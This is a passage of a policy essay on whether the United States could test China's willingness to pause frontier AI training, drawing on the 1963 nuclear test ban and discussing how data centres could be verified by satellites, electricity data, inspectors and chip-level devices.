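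Washington could test Beijing's willingness by proposing that no company in either country start a training run above a stated size for 90 days, and that inspectors from each side visit the other's ten largest data centres. The limit would start only once both governments had accepted, and the offer would expire after six months. If Beijing accepted and cheated throughout, an American lead of eight months would fall to about five.

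A refusal would be informative only if the terms were fair. Washington could improve the test by offering two versions, a freeze at present levels and a ceiling that China could still reach. If Beijing rejected the freeze but accepted the ceiling, it would be objecting to being held in second place rather than to limits. If it rejected both and suggested nothing else, *c*, the chance that Beijing accepts a serious offer, would look low at the top of the ladder. The six-month deadline matters too, because the Lima sentence took about a year to negotiate and a very short deadline might only measure how slowly Beijing's ministries work.

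The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests a pause with a delayed start. The two countries would build the monitoring first, then agree on a red line that would trigger the pause and on the safeguards that would end it. Companies would lose nothing until somebody crossed the line. Beijing could therefore accept the pause while giving up little, so the real test of its willingness would be the early monitoring.

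Beijing would be testing Washington as well. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a promise worth keeping today may not be worth keeping once AI has made America far stronger, and that the people who made it may have left office. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. An executive order would therefore be a weak basis for the offer. A law that bound American companies to the limit once China accepted would be stronger, though Congress shows little sign of passing one.

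**AI safety in parallel.** Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. He proposes that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers from both countries would meet to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control, and to learn how seriously the other side takes these dangers.

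Sheehan does not ask either government to trust the other. American officials can't simply take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a danger, but he argues that a long technical conversation usually shows whether people have worked on a problem. He rules out trading safety for chips, and says "we should walk away" if relief from the controls is all that Chinese officials want. Washington can therefore test whether they want anything else, and Beijing would have failed that test in Geneva if the harsher accounts of the meeting are right.

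The history of gene editing offers some support for this approach. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recalls that in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and required central approval for human gene-editing research, though no treaty obliged it to. However, China wasn't competing with America to edit babies' genes, so it gave up much less by adopting these rules than it would by limiting AI.

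Washington would also need something worth sharing. IFP (the Institute for Progress) wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's main tester of frontier models, at least $84 million a year. Neither side would promise any restraint, so China would have little to cheat on, but even years of successful exchanges would provide almost no evidence of whether Beijing would accept a pause. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough.

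### Kennedy's offer of June 1963

The Cold War offers a good example of a conditional offer. In *American University Commencement* (1963), a speech given on 10 June, President Kennedy announced that talks on a nuclear test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He also said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained too. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

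Kennedy gave up fairly little. American scientists could go on testing underground, and he could resume atmospheric tests if Moscow did. The offer worked partly because a nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect, so each side could tell whether the other was complying. Earlier technical work also helped. In a Hoover Institution history, James Goodby recalls that Soviet and Western scientists had agreed on a system for monitoring tests, in talks that President Eisenhower proposed in 1958.

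The treaty left out underground tests. They were harder to detect from abroad, and Moscow disliked the inspections that Washington wanted. So Kennedy's offer showed only that the Soviet government would accept a limit that others could check from a distance. The talks about letting inspectors in had failed.

Hawks can take a different lesson from the same history. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union started again, with dozens of tests in about two months, and the United States could not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. After the 1963 treaty, Washington funded a programme that kept its laboratories ready to resume testing. An American government that paused AI could keep its research teams and data centres ready, which would reduce the damage if China broke the agreement.

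More steps followed the treaty, including a UN agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. According to Russia Matters, the two governments consulted informally on these steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Kennedy's approach resembled a strategy by the psychologist Charles Osgood, in which one side takes a small friendly step and promises more if the other responds. The Belfer Center says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book and saw mistrust as a major obstacle in its own right.

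### What outsiders can see of a data centre

A large training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, but a large data centre is still hard to conceal. Each H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues estimate how long a secret cluster would take to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations, and how useful satellites and electricity data would be to a foreign government looking for it.

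| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellites | Electricity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some use | No use |
| 100 | 4 months | No use | No use |
| 16 | 2 years | No use | No use |

These times are short because 10²⁴ operations is a low limit. By the same arithmetic, a run a hundred times larger would occupy 10,000 hidden chips for about four months, or 1,000 chips for more than three years. Unless training methods improve a lot, a site that could train such a model quickly would therefore be big enough for satellites to find.

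Satellites cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, which is the main difference from the 1963 test ban. Inspectors could tell if they had regular access to the machines. Governments could also require slower cables between chips, because training needs much more traffic between them than running a finished model does. A country would have to admit foreign inspectors or accept foreign rules on the equipment in its data centres, so a verified pause resembles the ban on underground tests that Kennedy could not get.

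Devices built into the chips might one day replace most visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to withstand a government's secret attempts to cheat would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Adding the devices to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, they think, inspectors would have to stay on site or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

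Other problems have no good solution yet:

- **Finished models.** Nobody knows how well inspectors could check what a model is working on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because models could not yet contribute much to AI research. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that they did much of that research, so a pause on training alone would leave a large gap.
- **Human researchers.** The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 of them. The draft relies on interviews, on tracking where they work and on asylum for whistleblowers, but a few people with a new idea could still escape notice.
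- **Military sites.** The draft allows gentler checks at sensitive data centres, which are also where a government would be most likely to cheat.
- **Smuggled chips.** Sales records help inspectors find chips, but smugglers don't leave reliable ones, and smuggled chips may be a large part of China's supply.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on verification technology that governments can use without trusting each other. Hawks have as much reason to want this as advocates of an agreement do, since better verification would make it harder for China to cheat.

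The closest AI equivalent of Kennedy's offer would probably be a limit on something visible from space. Washington could publish a list of its largest data centres, invite Beijing to do the same, and offer to stop building sites above a certain size as long as China did. Each side could check the other's list against its own satellite images. Such a limit would be crude, since better chips would make existing sites more powerful, but it would test Beijing's willingness without first asking it to admit inspectors.

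### The risks of asking

Some hawks object that even an offer is dangerous, because talks could slow America while China carries on. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 show that the worry is reasonable. But those tests ended a pause that both countries had begun before they had a treaty, whereas an offer that takes effect only on acceptance would not restrict either country in the meantime. Talks might still slow America somewhat if companies held back investment because they expected a limit, or if officials postponed tighter export controls to protect the negotiations. An expiry date on the offer would keep such delays short, and Washington could state at the outset that export controls would continue during the talks.

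Espionage is a harder problem. Sheehan accepts that testing for a dangerous ability is sometimes hard to separate from learning how to build it. His rule is to share a technique if it makes a model much safer and only slightly more capable, for example 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. It would let the two countries discuss how to run a safe laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices make dangerous compounds, but not the methods that get a model to help. Inspections are riskier than such talks. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but an inspector could still remember what he saw.

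Former American officials argue that Washington would also gain information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, who said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Without it, she added, America would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may reassure Americans, but a Chinese security official would fear that outcome, which gives even an honest government in Beijing one more reason to send delegates who say very little.

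Making no offer has risks too. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that believed America was about to gain overwhelming power through AI might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They doubt that Washington could fully reassure a government that was certain of this. But no government is certain today, so even a partly credible promise of restraint might prevent an attack.
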